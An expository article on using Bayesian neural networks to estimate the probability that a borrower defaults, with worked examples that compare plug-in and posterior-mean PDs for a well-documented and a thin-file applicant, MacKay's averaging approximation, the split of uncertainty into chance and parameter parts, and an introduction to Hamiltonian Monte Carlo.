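# Bayesian Neural Networks and the Uncertainty of Default Probabilities in Lending

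## Default probabilities and what a single estimate leaves out

A default probability, or PD, is the probability that a borrower fails to repay as agreed within a set period, usually a year. Lenders estimate PDs from records of past loans, sometimes with a neural network. An ordinary network returns one PD per applicant, while a Bayesian neural network (BNN) returns a distribution of PDs. A wider distribution indicates that the loan records leave more uncertainty about the applicant's PD.

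Two applicants for the same loan might both have a PD of 2%. Thousands of the lender's past borrowers had an income, debt load and repayment record much like the first applicant's, and about one in fifty of them defaulted. The second applicant arrived in the country recently, works freelance and has two months of credit history, and almost no past borrowers were similar. Lenders call such a person a thin-file applicant. A point-estimate network, which training has reduced to a single set of weights, outputs 0.02 for both. The lender cannot tell from that number that one estimate is based on thousands of similar cases and the other on hardly any.

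*Propensity-to-Pay* (2020), a paper on predicting which customers will pay, gives the example of a classifier for pictures of cats and dogs. If the classifier is shown a picture of a person, it still has to divide its probability between cat and dog, because it has no output for "neither". More training of the usual kind does not fix this.

Mbuvha, Boulkaibet and Marwala (2019), in *Automatic Relevance Determination Bayesian Neural Networks for Credit Card Default Modelling*, argued that BNNs can fill this gap in lending. They objected that ordinary networks and tree-based models give a PD without indicating its uncertainty, and they listed a predictive distribution of the PD among the advantages of BNNs for credit decision makers. Their experiments tested how well the networks ranked and classified borrowers, but not whether the distribution itself was useful. MacKay (1992), in *The evidence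 framework applied to classification networks*, had already argued for the underlying idea that a classifier's output should be an average over all plausible settings of its parameters.

### From a PD to a decision

A PD becomes a sum of money once the lender combines it with two other quantities. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the amount owed that the lender loses if the borrower defaults, after selling any collateral and recovering what it can. Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount owed at that moment. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), a guide to the capital rules by the international committee of bank supervisors, multiplies the three to get the expected loss:

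$$\text{EL} = \text{PD} \times \text{EAD} \times \text{LGD}$$

A loan of €10,000 with a PD of 2% and an LGD of 60% has an expected loss of €120. This is the average over many such loans, each of which loses either nothing or €6,000. Banks treat the expected loss as a cost of doing business and cover it through interest and provisions. The current rulebook from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) still includes PD, LGD and exposure at default among the components banks use to calculate their capital.

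Expected loss also yields an approval cut-off, the highest PD at which the lender will still make the loan. Suppose that the lender earns a margin $m$ on each euro if the borrower repays, after funding and running costs, and loses a share $L$ of it if the borrower defaults. The expected profit per euro is $(1-p)m - pL$, where $p$ is the PD, and this is positive as long as

$$p < \frac{m}{m+L}.$$

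With a margin of 3% and an LGD of 60%, the cut-off is about 4.8%. Both applicants pass, each with an expected profit of €174 on €10,000. Real cut-offs also depend on competition, the cost of capital and the law, but the lender still compares a PD with a threshold.

### How a network arrives at one PD

A small feed-forward network computes a PD in three steps. It first forms several weighted sums of the applicant's data $x_i$ (income, credit limit, months in arrears and so on) and bends each sum with a non-linear function $\Psi$. The results are the "hidden units" $h_j$. A further weighted sum of the hidden units gives a number $a$, the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the PD divided by one minus the PD. The last step turns the log-odds back into a probability:

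$$h_j = \Psi\Big(c_j + \sum_i w_{ij}x_i\Big), \qquad a = b + \sum_j v_j h_j, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

A PD of 2% corresponds to log-odds of about −3.9. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7, which raises the PD from 2% to 5.3%. The network of Mbuvha and colleagues had 23 inputs, five hidden units, and 126 adjustable numbers, including the constants $b$ and $c_j$. Here, "weights" means all of these adjustable numbers, and $\mathbf{w}$ stands for the whole set.

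Training looks for weights that fit the past loans. Each loan $n$ has an outcome $t_n$, equal to 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not, and the usual measure of misfit is the cross-entropy:

$$E(\mathbf{w}) = -\sum_n \big[\,t_n \ln p_n + (1-t_n)\ln(1-p_n)\,\big]$$

A borrower with a PD of 2% adds 0.02 to this sum if they repay and 3.9 if they default. Starting from random weights, the training program repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the total, and it stops when it finds no further improvement. The cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the recorded outcomes, so the weights that minimize it are the ones that make those outcomes most probable. These weights are called the maximum-likelihood estimate.

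A flexible network can fit noise in the records as easily as real patterns. The common remedy is weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero by adding a penalty $\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum w^2$ to the cross-entropy. Training still produces a single set of weights, which may not be the best overall, since a different random start can lead to a different minimum. The PD computed from these weights is the plug-in PD.

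### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A simple example without a network shows what the minimum leaves out. Suppose a group of borrowers all have the same unknown PD and default independently. One lender has seen 1 default among 50 such borrowers, and another has seen 100 among 5,000. Minimising the cross-entropy gives an estimate of 2% in both cases.

The likelihood of a candidate PD is the probability of the observed defaults if that PD were true. The first lender's record is only 1.4 times as probable under a PD of 2% as under a PD of 4%, so 4% remains plausible. For the second lender, the ratio is about 60 trillion, which rules out 4%. Both likelihoods peak at the same PD, but the second is much narrower. A point estimate leaves out this difference because it gives only the location of the peak.

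Bayesian statistics keeps both. It begins with a prior, a distribution that describes which PDs are plausible before any data come in, multiplies it by the likelihood, and rescales the product so that it adds up to one. The result is the posterior, the distribution of plausible PDs after the data. Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, worked through this case for banks that see few defaults. With a uniform prior, which treats every PD from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, $D$ defaults among $N$ borrowers give a Beta distribution with parameters $D+1$ and $N-D+1$. Its mean is $(D+1)/(N+2)$. For three groups with the same default rate the formula gives:

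| Borrowers | Defaults | Observed rate | Posterior mean | Central 90% of the posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 3.8% | 0.7% to 9.0% |
| 500 | 10 | 2% | 2.2% | 1.2% to 3.4% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 2% | 2.0% | 1.7% to 2.4% |

The uncertainty in an estimated probability of default (PD) depends more on the number of defaults than on the number of loans. *Endogenous Derivation and Forecast of Lifetime PDs* (2015) reports that estimates become unreliable and volatile when there are fewer than ten defaults. A lender can therefore have many borrowers of a given type and still know little about their PD if almost none of them has defaulted yet.

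The mean of 3.8% in the first row is nearly twice the observed rate because of the prior. A uniform prior puts half its weight on PDs above 50%, which no lender believes of its customers, and one default among 50 borrowers is too little evidence to remove that effect completely. The European Central Bank's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) use the Jeffreys prior to check banks' PDs, which adds one half where the uniform prior adds one. With this prior, the mean for the smallest group drops to 2.9%, while the mean for the largest stays at 2.0%. The choice of prior matters most for thin-file applicants, for whom a lender would also most like to have the distribution.

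The other questionable assumption is that borrowers default independently. Borrowers share an economy, so 1,000 of them in one calm year provide less evidence than 1,000 independent borrowers would. Tasche calculated that one default among 1,000 independent borrowers gives a posterior mean of 0.2%. The mean rose to 1.7% when he included a common economic factor, with a strength in the middle of the range that the Basel rules use for companies. The cross-entropy has a separate term for each borrower, so it treats defaults as independent given the inputs. A BNN that uses it as its likelihood makes the same assumption, which alone can make its posterior too narrow when the data come from a single year.

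One can give each class of borrower its own posterior, as *Predicting Credit Default Probabilities Using Bayesian Statistics and Monte Carlo Simulations* (2021) does for rating grades, on the assumption that defaults in one grade do not affect defaults in another. A network has no such compartments. All borrowers share the same weights, so the unknown quantity is now the entire set of weights, but the recipe carries over:

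$$p(\mathbf{w} \mid \text{loan data}) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-E(\mathbf{w}) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum w^2\Big)$$

The first term in the bracket is the likelihood from the cross-entropy. The second is a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, and it is identical to the weight-decay penalty. Training with weight decay therefore finds only the highest point of this distribution, while a BNN tries to keep the whole distribution. Many sets of weights fit the records about equally well. For the first applicant, they should all give a PD near 2%, because the records include thousands of similar borrowers. The records don't constrain the second applicant's PD in this way, so one good set of weights may give 0.5% and another 8%.

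### Chance and parameter uncertainty

Even if the lender knew that the first applicant's PD was exactly 2%, it could not know whether this applicant would default. This is chance uncertainty, which the technical literature calls aleatoric, and more records of similar borrowers do not reduce it. Parameter uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about the PD itself, and it is large for the second applicant. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey of the field, locates this uncertainty in the posterior over the weights, which concentrates as the data grow without limit, so that the uncertainty vanishes. In lending, the added data must also cover borrowers like the applicant, because a lender would learn very little about newly arrived freelancers from another million salaried borrowers with long credit histories.

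The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what the lender records. Suppose a group with a PD of 2% consists of people with steady contracts, who default at a rate of 1%, and people without them, who default at 5%. A lender that asks about contracts can give these people two different PDs, which account for some of the variation that would otherwise look like chance. The next section gives the formula that separates the two kinds of uncertainty for a single applicant.

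Bank supervisors were interested in parameter uncertainty long before anyone proposed BNNs for credit cards. The Basel II rules, which Tasche quotes, required banks to add to their estimates a margin of conservatism "related to the likely range of errors", and a larger one where the data were poor. Banks commonly complied by replacing the observed default rate with an upper confidence bound. For one default among 1,000 independent borrowers, the observed rate is 0.1% and the 90% bound is 0.39%. Tasche proved that, for independent defaults in a single year, these bounds equal quantiles of a Bayesian posterior under a prior slightly more pessimistic than the uniform one. Credit risk departments were therefore already using posterior distributions, in effect, for whole portfolios, and a BNN would extend the practice to individual applicants.

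### Ranking and calibration

Lenders judge a PD model on two properties, and a model can have either without the other. The first is discriminatory power, the ability to rank riskier borrowers above safer ones. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher PD than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. It is 0.5 for random ordering and 1 for perfect ordering. The second is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed default rates. For example, about 2% of borrowers with a stated PD of 2% should default.

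A high AUC does not guarantee correct PDs, because the AUC depends only on the order in which the model ranks borrowers. Halving every PD leaves that order and the AUC unchanged. But the calculated expected loss on the €10,000 loan falls from €120 to €60, and borrowers whose true PD is 8% may now get an estimate of 4%, below a cut-off of 4.8%. Conversely, a model that gives every applicant the portfolio's average default rate is perfectly calibrated for the portfolio as a whole but has an AUC of 0.5.

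For this reason the ECB has banks test the two separately. Its calibration test uses the same method as the coin example. For each rating grade, the bank combines the year's defaults with the Jeffreys prior to form a Beta posterior, then uses it to compute the probability that the true PD is at or below the stated one. If a grade has a stated PD of 2% and 30 of its 1,000 customers default, that probability is under 2%, which is a strong sign that the stated PD is too low.

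A calibration test checks groups of borrowers, so it can miss errors that affect only a few thin-file borrowers. Suppose the lender assigns a PD of 2% to all 1,000 customers in the grade. This is correct for 980 of them, but the other 20 are thin-file borrowers with a true PD of 10%. The expected number of defaults is then 21.6 instead of 20. Chance alone moves the count by four or five in a typical year, so the grade will usually pass. The lender's PD for those 20 people is too low by a factor of five, and neither the AUC nor the calibration test is likely to reveal the error.

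## How uncertain weights become a distribution of default probabilities

A lender wants a distribution over the applicant's PD rather than the network's weights. The lender can get one by drawing many sets of weights from the posterior, running the applicant's data through the network with each set, and collecting the PDs.

### From the posterior to a set of PDs

Bayes' rule for the weights, as Mbuvha and colleagues applied it to credit card default, is

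$$P(\mathbf{w}\mid\text{loan data})=\frac{P(\text{loan data}\mid\mathbf{w})\,P(\mathbf{w})}{P(\text{loan data})}$$

The numerator is the likelihood times the prior. The denominator, known as the evidence, is the likelihood averaged over all the weights the prior allows. It is the same for every set of weights, so it does not affect how plausible one set is relative to another. But it helps in choosing between models. MacKay used it to set the strength of weight decay and to rank networks with different numbers of hidden units.

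The posterior of a neural network has no simple formula that would give the PD distribution directly, so the usual method is to sample. A computer draws $S$ complete sets of weights, $\mathbf{w}^{(1)},\dots,\mathbf{w}^{(S)}$, in proportion to their posterior probability. The next section explains how. Each set defines a network that turns the applicant's data $\mathbf{x}$ into log-odds and then into a PD, $p^{(s)}$. The $S$ values of $p^{(s)}$ approximate the applicant's PD distribution.

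Suppose the lender draws five networks and applies them to the two applicants from the previous section. For the thin-file applicant, the networks give log-odds of −5.2, −4.4, −3.9, −3.4 and −2.6, which correspond to PDs of 0.5%, 1.2%, 2.0%, 3.2% and 6.9%. For the well-documented applicant, the same networks might give PDs of 1.7%, 2.3%, 2.0%, 1.4% and 2.9%, a much narrower range.

The mean and variance of the PD distribution come straight from the draws. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, use the ordinary sample formulas:

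$$\bar p=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p^{(s)},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(p)\approx\frac{1}{S-1}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(p^{(s)}-\bar p\big)^2$$

There is no need to weight the draws by the posterior, because more plausible networks already appear more often. The thin-file applicant's five PDs have a mean of 2.8% and a median of 2.0%. The mean is higher because the PDs extend much further above the median than below it, even though the log-odds are symmetric around −3.9.

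### Three outputs that are easy to confuse

A BNN can supply three different things under the name of "the PD":

- The plug-in PD, from the best-fitting weights, is the only one that a point-estimate network supplies.
- The mean PD is the average over the posterior.
- The PD distribution is the whole spread of values behind that average.

The phrase "predictive distribution" causes much of the confusion. If a network predicted a borrower's income next year, its predictive distribution would be a curve over possible incomes, and uncertainty about the weights would make the curve wider. Default has only two possible outcomes. The predictive distribution consists of the probability of default and the probability of repayment, and the second is one minus the first. One number therefore describes it completely:

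$$P(\text{default}\mid\mathbf{x},\text{loan data})=\int p(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{w})\,P(\mathbf{w}\mid\text{loan data})\,d\mathbf{w}$$

This is the mean PD. Chang (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, also calls such a prediction the Bayesian model average, since it averages the predictions of all plausible models, weighted by their posterior probability. The "predictive distribution of the PD" that Mbuvha and colleagues listed among the advantages of BNNs must instead be the spread of $p(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{w})$ inside the integral.

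Averaging removes that spread. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates this with two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other has an unknown bias, with every bias equally plausible. The probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both. Likewise, one lender may be sure that an applicant's PD is 3%, while another thinks it could be anywhere from 0.4% to 10%, with an average of 3%. Both should give the same odds of default, but they differ in how much they would change those odds after seeing some similar borrowers repay or default.

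MacKay proposed giving every classifier two sets of outputs. The first comes from the best-fitting weights, and training uses it to calculate the error. The second is averaged over the uncertain weights and is used for predictions and decisions. In lending, the first is the plug-in PD and the second is the mean PD. His method obtains the PD distribution as an intermediate step in computing the mean PD.

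### Why the log-odds are roughly normal

MacKay's derivation starts at the peak of the posterior, $\mathbf{w}^*$. Let $M(\mathbf{w})$ be the cross-entropy plus the weight-decay penalty, so that the posterior is proportional to $e^{-M(\mathbf{w})}$. Close to its minimum, $M$ is approximately a quadratic bowl:

$$M(\mathbf{w})\approx M(\mathbf{w}^*)+\tfrac12(\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}^*)^{\top}\mathbf{A}\,(\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}^*)$$

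The matrix $\mathbf{A}$ contains the second derivatives of $M$, which measure how steeply the fit worsens in each direction. The exponential of a negative quadratic has the form of a normal distribution, so the weights are approximately normal, with mean $\mathbf{w}^*$ and covariance matrix $\mathbf{A}^{-1}$. The variance is small in steep directions because the loan records determine the weights well there.

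The next step approximates the applicant's log-odds by a straight line in the weights:

$$a(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{w})\approx a+\mathbf{g}^{\top}(\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}^*)$$

Here $a$ is the log-odds at the best-fitting weights, and $\mathbf{g}$ lists how much this applicant's log-odds change when each weight changes a little. A weighted sum of normal variables is itself normal. The applicant's log-odds therefore have a normal distribution with centre $a$ and variance

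$$s^2=\mathbf{g}^{\top}\mathbf{A}^{-1}\mathbf{g}$$

Every applicant shares the same $\mathbf{A}$, but $\mathbf{g}$ differs between applicants, so a single posterior can give one applicant a narrow PD distribution and another a wide one.

A model with two uncertain weights, one for income and one for credit limit, shows the effect. Suppose the inputs are standardized, so that 1 is well above average and −1 well below, and that they nearly always rose and fell together in past loans. Those loans then provide good evidence about the sum of the two weights but little about how to divide it between them. Let each weight have a variance of 0.27, with a covariance of −0.225. An applicant who is high on both inputs has $\mathbf{g}=(1,1)$, so $s^2=0.27+0.27-0.45=0.09$ and $s=0.3$. An applicant with a high income and a low limit, such as a well-paid recent immigrant, has $\mathbf{g}=(1,-1)$. The covariance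 now increases the total, so $s^2=0.27+0.27+0.45=0.99$ and $s$ is about 1. The weights are equally uncertain in both calculations, but the second applicant has an unusual combination of ordinary values, which checking each input separately would miss.

For a single group of $N$ borrowers with the same PD $p$, the curvature $A$ for the log-odds is $Np(1-p)$ if the prior is weak. At low PDs this is close to the number of defaults, so $s$ is roughly one divided by the square root of that number. One default among 50 borrowers gives an $s$ of about 1, eleven defaults give 0.3, and a hundred give 0.1. A network has to estimate many weights from the same records, so 0.3 is a reasonable value even for an applicant who resembles thousands of past borrowers.

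The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) show the behaviour a lender would hope for. A model trained on points from a sine curve between −π and π outputs a larger standard deviation outside that range, where its predictions go wrong. Valdenegro-Toro points out that this uncertainty has to be compared with that inside the training range. Similarly, an $s$ of 1 is more informative to a lender when most applicants have an $s$ of 0.3.

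The quadratic and linear approximations describe only one peak of a posterior that may have several. The next section covers the bias this can introduce.

### MacKay's averaging formula

If the log-odds are normally distributed, the PD has a logit-normal distribution. Its median is the plug-in PD, because the sigmoid, the function that turns log-odds into probabilities, keeps them in the same order. Its mean is harder to find, because the average of the sigmoid over a normal distribution has no simple formula.

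MacKay's approximation replaces the sigmoid with a similar curve that does have one. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, and Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, both go through the argument:

1. Replace the sigmoid by $\Phi(\lambda a)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The sigmoid has a slope of $1/4$ at $a=0$, and the replacement has a slope of $\lambda/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The slopes match if $\lambda^2=\pi/8$.
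2. $\Phi(\lambda a)$ is the probability that normal noise with a variance of $8/\pi$ falls below $a$. If the log-odds are themselves normal with variance $s^2$, the two variances add up to $8/\pi+s^2$. The average is therefore $\Phi\big(\lambda a/\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}\big)$.
3. Change $\Phi(\lambda\,\cdot)$ back into the sigmoid.

The result is

$$\text{mean PD}\approx\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

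The square root is greater than 1 whenever there is any uncertainty, so the formula moves the log-odds towards zero and the probability towards 50%. MacKay called this moderation. It never moves a probability across 50%, so it doesn't change which of two outcomes is predicted to be more likely. But lenders use cut-offs near 5%, and moderation can raise an applicant's default probability from just below the cut-off to above it.

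MacKay tested the method on an artificial two-class problem, training networks on 300 points and comparing their plug-in and averaged outputs on 5,000 test points. Averaging improved performance overall but made some of the good networks slightly worse. Moderation pulls every probability towards 50%, which helps an overconfident network and hurts one whose probabilities were already about right. Even with a correct prior and a suitable network, averaging gives the best predictions only in expectation, so a particular set of weights can happen to be closer to the truth than the average.

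### The two applicants in figures

Both applicants have a plug-in PD of 2%, or log-odds of −3.89. Let $s$, the standard deviation of the log-odds, be 0.3 for the well-documented applicant and 1 for the thin-file applicant. The central 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, so the thin-file applicant's log-odds run from −5.54 to −2.25, which corresponds to PDs of 0.4% to 9.6%. The other figures are numerical averages over the normal distribution of the log-odds.

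| | Well-documented applicant | Thin-file applicant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plug-in PD | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Standard deviation of the log-odds ($s$) | 0.3 | 1 |
| Mean PD | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| Mean PD by MacKay's formula | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| Central 90% of the PD distribution | 1.2% to 3.2% | 0.4% to 9.6% |
| Standard deviation of the PD | 0.6 points | 3.5 points |
| Probability that the PD is above 4.8% | 0.1% | 19% |

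The thin-file applicant's mean PD is 50% higher than the plug-in PD, even though the log-odds are as likely to be above the best estimate as below it. If they are one unit above it, the PD rises by 3.3 points to 5.3%. If they are one unit below it, the PD falls by only 1.3 points to 0.7%. Equal and opposite errors in the log-odds therefore don't cancel out in the PD, on which the lender's losses depend.

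The lender needs enough draws to see this. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, uses 100 sets of weights in its image benchmark. With 100 independent draws, the thin-file applicant's mean PD would have a standard error of about 0.35 points. The top of the 90% range is harder to estimate because only about five draws lie above it. The estimate would fall between 8% and 12% about two times in three. A credit network with about 100 weights runs fast enough that a lender can easily take thousands of draws.

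MacKay's formula overstates the thin-file applicant's mean PD by about 15% because it matches the replacement curve to the sigmoid at log-odds of zero. According to the astronomy textbook, accuracy matters most for classification at the decision boundary, which is at log-odds of zero only when the cut-off is 50%. A cut-off of 4.8% corresponds to log-odds of about −3. At −3.89, the replacement curve gives 0.7% where the sigmoid gives 2%. Changing back to the sigmoid at the end corrects only part of the error.

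Holmes, Arps and Reale (2026) computed the exact averages for a grid of values in *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution*. Their table covers probabilities above one half, but by symmetry it also applies to low ones. With $s=1$, the mean PD is 2.8% at log-odds of −4 and 3.5% at −3.75, on either side of the 3.1% in the example. The relative error of MacKay's formula is largest for the safest borrowers. For a plug-in PD of 22%, the formula gives 25.7% and the exact mean is 26.1%, while for a plug-in PD of 0.52%, the formula gives 1.16% and the exact mean is 0.85%.

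At low PDs, a better shortcut is to approximate the mean PD as the plug-in PD times $e^{s^2/2}$, which gives 3.3% for the thin-file applicant. This works because the sigmoid is then close to the exponential function, whose average over a normal distribution has an exact formula. But the lender hardly needs a shortcut, because a computer can average one curve over one normal distribution almost instantly. Holmes and colleagues also offer a fast approximation to the mean, with an average error of about six billionths.

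### Splitting the uncertainty about one applicant

The PD distribution makes it possible to separate chance uncertainty from parameter uncertainty. Let $t$ be 1 if the applicant defaults and 0 if not. If the lender knew the PD, the variance of $t$ would be $p(1-p)$, which is chance uncertainty. Since the lender has only a distribution for $p$, it takes the average of $p(1-p)$ and adds the variance of $p$ itself:

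$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(t)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}_{\text{chance}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p)}_{\text{parameter}}$$

If $\bar p$ is the mean PD, the chance term is $\bar p-\mathbb{E}[p^2]$ and the parameter term is $\mathbb{E}[p^2]-\bar p^2$. They sum to $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, so the total depends only on the mean PD. If the PD distribution widens around the same mean, parameter uncertainty rises and chance uncertainty falls by the same amount.

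Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, derive this split and give each part a practical meaning. Suppose the lender states a probability of default and incurs a penalty equal to the squared difference between that probability and the outcome. For the thin-file applicant, the lender does best to state 3.1%, which gives an expected penalty of 0.0301. If the lender learned the true PD first, the expected penalty would be 0.0289. The difference of 0.0012 is the parameter uncertainty, the part of the penalty that better knowledge of the PD could avoid. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) gives the same split for networks whose outputs are linear in the weights, as in MacKay's approximation, and *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) uses it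 for a different kind of classifier. Researchers disagree about how well estimates separate the two parts in practice, which a later section discusses.

By this measure, parameter uncertainty accounts for about 4% of the variance in the thin-file applicant's outcome and 0.2% of the variance in the well-documented applicant's. The 4% is small, even though the thin-file applicant's PD might be 0.4% or 9.6%, because a rare event is hard to predict even when its probability is known. At low PDs, the parameter share is roughly the mean PD times the square of the relative spread, which is the standard deviation of the PD divided by its mean. The thin-file applicant has a mean PD of 3.1% and a relative spread of 1.12, so the share is about $1.12^2\times3.1\%$, or 4%. With the same relative spread and a mean PD of 0.3%, it would be about 0.4%.

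Many papers measure uncertainty with entropy instead of variance. The entropy of a yes-or-no outcome is $H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is zero when the outcome is certain and highest at 50%. The total uncertainty is $H(\bar p)$, the chance part is the average of $H(p)$ over the posterior, and the parameter part is the difference, known as the mutual information. For the thin-file applicant, these are 0.1385, 0.1244 and 0.0141. Parameter uncertainty is therefore 10% of the total, a different share from the one variance gives for the same PD distribution. A lender that wants to set a limit on this share must therefore decide which measure to use.

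Toure and Stephens object to the plain variance because it shrinks towards zero for rare classes, however strongly the networks disagree about them. They divide the variance of each class by twice its mean and sum the results to approximate the mutual information. For the thin-file applicant, this gives 0.020 instead of the exact 0.014 because the PD distribution has a long upper tail. They also provide a check for this problem and used 0.3 as the limit for a reliable result. The thin-file applicant's value is about 1.3. Because there are only two outcomes, the lender can calculate the mutual information directly from the draws.

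An approximation for the variance has a similar weakness. Mucsányi and colleagues combine MacKay's formula with a matching one for the average of $p^2$, which makes the parameter share equal to $1-1/\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}$ at every PD. With $s=1$ the share is 15%, nearly four times the correct share for the thin-file applicant, and the standard deviation of the PD is 7.2 points instead of 3.5. These formulas save a lot of computation in image classifiers with a thousand classes, but a lender with two outcomes and low PDs should average numerically.

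One reason the 4% can matter to a lender is that more information can reduce it. For example, a year of repayments from similar borrowers could show that the applicant's PD is closer to 1% or to 8%.

The other reason is that chance averages out over many loans and a shared error does not. Suppose the lender makes 1,000 loans to thin-file applicants who all have the same unknown PD. Chance alone would give their default rate a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points. Uncertainty about the PD contributes a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the same as for a single loan, and now accounts for 98% of the variance. This is an extreme case, because real applicants share only some of their uncertainty. For two applicants with gradients $\mathbf{g}_1$ and $\mathbf{g}_2$, the covariance of their log-odds is $\mathbf{g}_1^{\top}\mathbf{A}^{-1}\mathbf{g}_2$. In the example with two weights,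 this covariance is zero between the applicant who is high on both inputs and the one with a high income and a low limit, but two applicants who both have a high income and a low limit share all their uncertainty.

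## Methods for computing the posterior

A computer can easily calculate how plausible one set of weights is relative to another. Drawing sets of weights in proportion to their plausibility is much harder, and researchers have worked on it since the early 1990s. In 2026 they still use one of the oldest methods, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, to check faster ones. Many practitioners train an ensemble of ordinary networks instead, and lenders can now get a mean PD from a pretrained tabular network without doing any training themselves.

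### Why the posterior has no formula

For a group of borrowers who share one PD, $p$, each repayment multiplies the posterior density by $1-p$ and each default multiplies it by $p$. Only the exponents of $p$ and $1-p$ change, so with a uniform prior the result is a Beta distribution. In a network, the factor for each loan depends on all the weights through several non-linear functions. Mbuvha and colleagues trained on 21,000 credit card records, and the product of that many factors has no standard form.

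The height of the posterior at $\mathbf{w}$ is proportional to $e^{-M(\mathbf{w})}$, where $M$ is again the cross-entropy plus the weight-decay penalty. Turning heights into probabilities requires the evidence, a total over all possible weights. With 126 weights, a grid with only ten values per weight would have $10^{126}$ points.

The posterior also has many peaks. The five hidden units, together with their weights, can be ordered in 120 ways without changing any applicant's PD, so the duplicate peaks this creates are harmless. But other peaks can belong to networks that fit the records equally well and give thin-file applicants different PDs. A method that explores only one peak misses those differences.

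### The normal approximation

MacKay's normal approximation, derived in the previous section, is also known as the Laplace approximation. After ordinary training, the main additional work is computing and inverting the matrix $\mathbf{A}$ of second derivatives. With 126 weights, the matrix has 15,876 entries, and a computer inverts it in milliseconds. A million weights would give a trillion entries, so users of large networks keep only part of the matrix, such as the diagonal or the block for the last layer.

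Mbuvha and colleagues justify the normal approximation by the central limit theorem, under which the posterior approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows. The error can still be large when there are few defaults.

Suppose that 2 of 100 borrowers default and that the prior makes all values of the log-odds equally plausible. The posterior density of the log-odds is then proportional to $p^2(1-p)^{98}$, which peaks at a PD of 2%. The corresponding posterior for the PD is a Beta distribution with parameters 2 and 98, whose mean is also 2%.

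The normal approximation has the same peak, at log-odds of −3.89. The curvature there is $100\times0.02\times0.98=1.96$, so the standard deviation is $s=1/\sqrt{1.96}=0.71$. Averaging the sigmoid over this normal distribution gives a mean PD of 2.5%.

| Prior | Calculation | Mean PD | Central 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat in the log-odds | Exact | 2.0% | 0.4% to 4.7% |
| Flat in the log-odds | Normal approximation | 2.5% | 0.6% to 6.2% |
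| Jeffreys | Exact | 2.5% | 0.6% to 5.4% |
| Flat in the PD | Exact | 2.9% | 0.8% to 6.1% |

The normal approximation is too high because it is symmetric in log-odds. PDs of 0.5% and 7.6% are equally far from 2% on that scale, so the approximation makes them equally plausible, but two defaults among 100 borrowers are about six times as probable under a PD of 0.5% as under 7.6%.

Averaging over the posterior need not raise the PD. With a prior flat in the log-odds, the mean PD equals the plug-in PD because the posterior's skew exactly offsets the sigmoid's curvature. The approximation alone adds half a percentage point, and a prior flat in the PD adds nearly a full percentage point.

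The same caveat applies to the thin-file applicant's mean PD of 3.1% in the previous section. An $s$ of 1 corresponds to about one default among 50 borrowers, for which the exact mean under the same flat prior is again 2.0%. The increase to 3.1% came from assuming that the log-odds were normal. This approximation becomes more accurate as defaults accumulate, and with 20 defaults among 1,000 borrowers it gives a mean of 2.05%.

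A prior that is flat in the log-odds isn't safe to use routinely, though. If none of the 100 borrowers had defaulted, the posterior density would concentrate near a PD of zero and its integral would be infinite.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which Radford Neal introduced for neural networks in the 1990s, draws from the posterior itself. Older samplers propose a random jump in the weights and reject it if the fit gets much worse. With a hundred weights, nearly every large jump makes the fit much worse, so those samplers advance in tiny steps. HMC treats $M(\mathbf{w})$ as a landscape and the current weights as a ball rolling over it, which lets it travel far while staying among plausible weights. Each draw takes three steps:

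1. Give the ball a random momentum $\mathbf{r}$, with one standard normal number per weight.
2. Follow its motion with "leapfrog" steps of size $\epsilon$. Each one changes the momentum by $-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla M(\mathbf{w})$, moves the weights by $\epsilon\mathbf{r}$, and changes the momentum again by $-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla M(\mathbf{w})$ at the new position.
3. Compare the total energy $H=M(\mathbf{w})+\frac12\mathbf{r}^{\top}\mathbf{r}$ at the start and the end. Accept the new weights with probability $\min(1,e^{-(H_{\text{end}}-H_{\text{start}})})$, and otherwise count the old weights again.

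A real ball without friction would keep its energy constant. Leapfrog steps have a finite size, so they change the energy slightly, and the acceptance test corrects for this. The evidence cancels because the test uses only a difference in energy.

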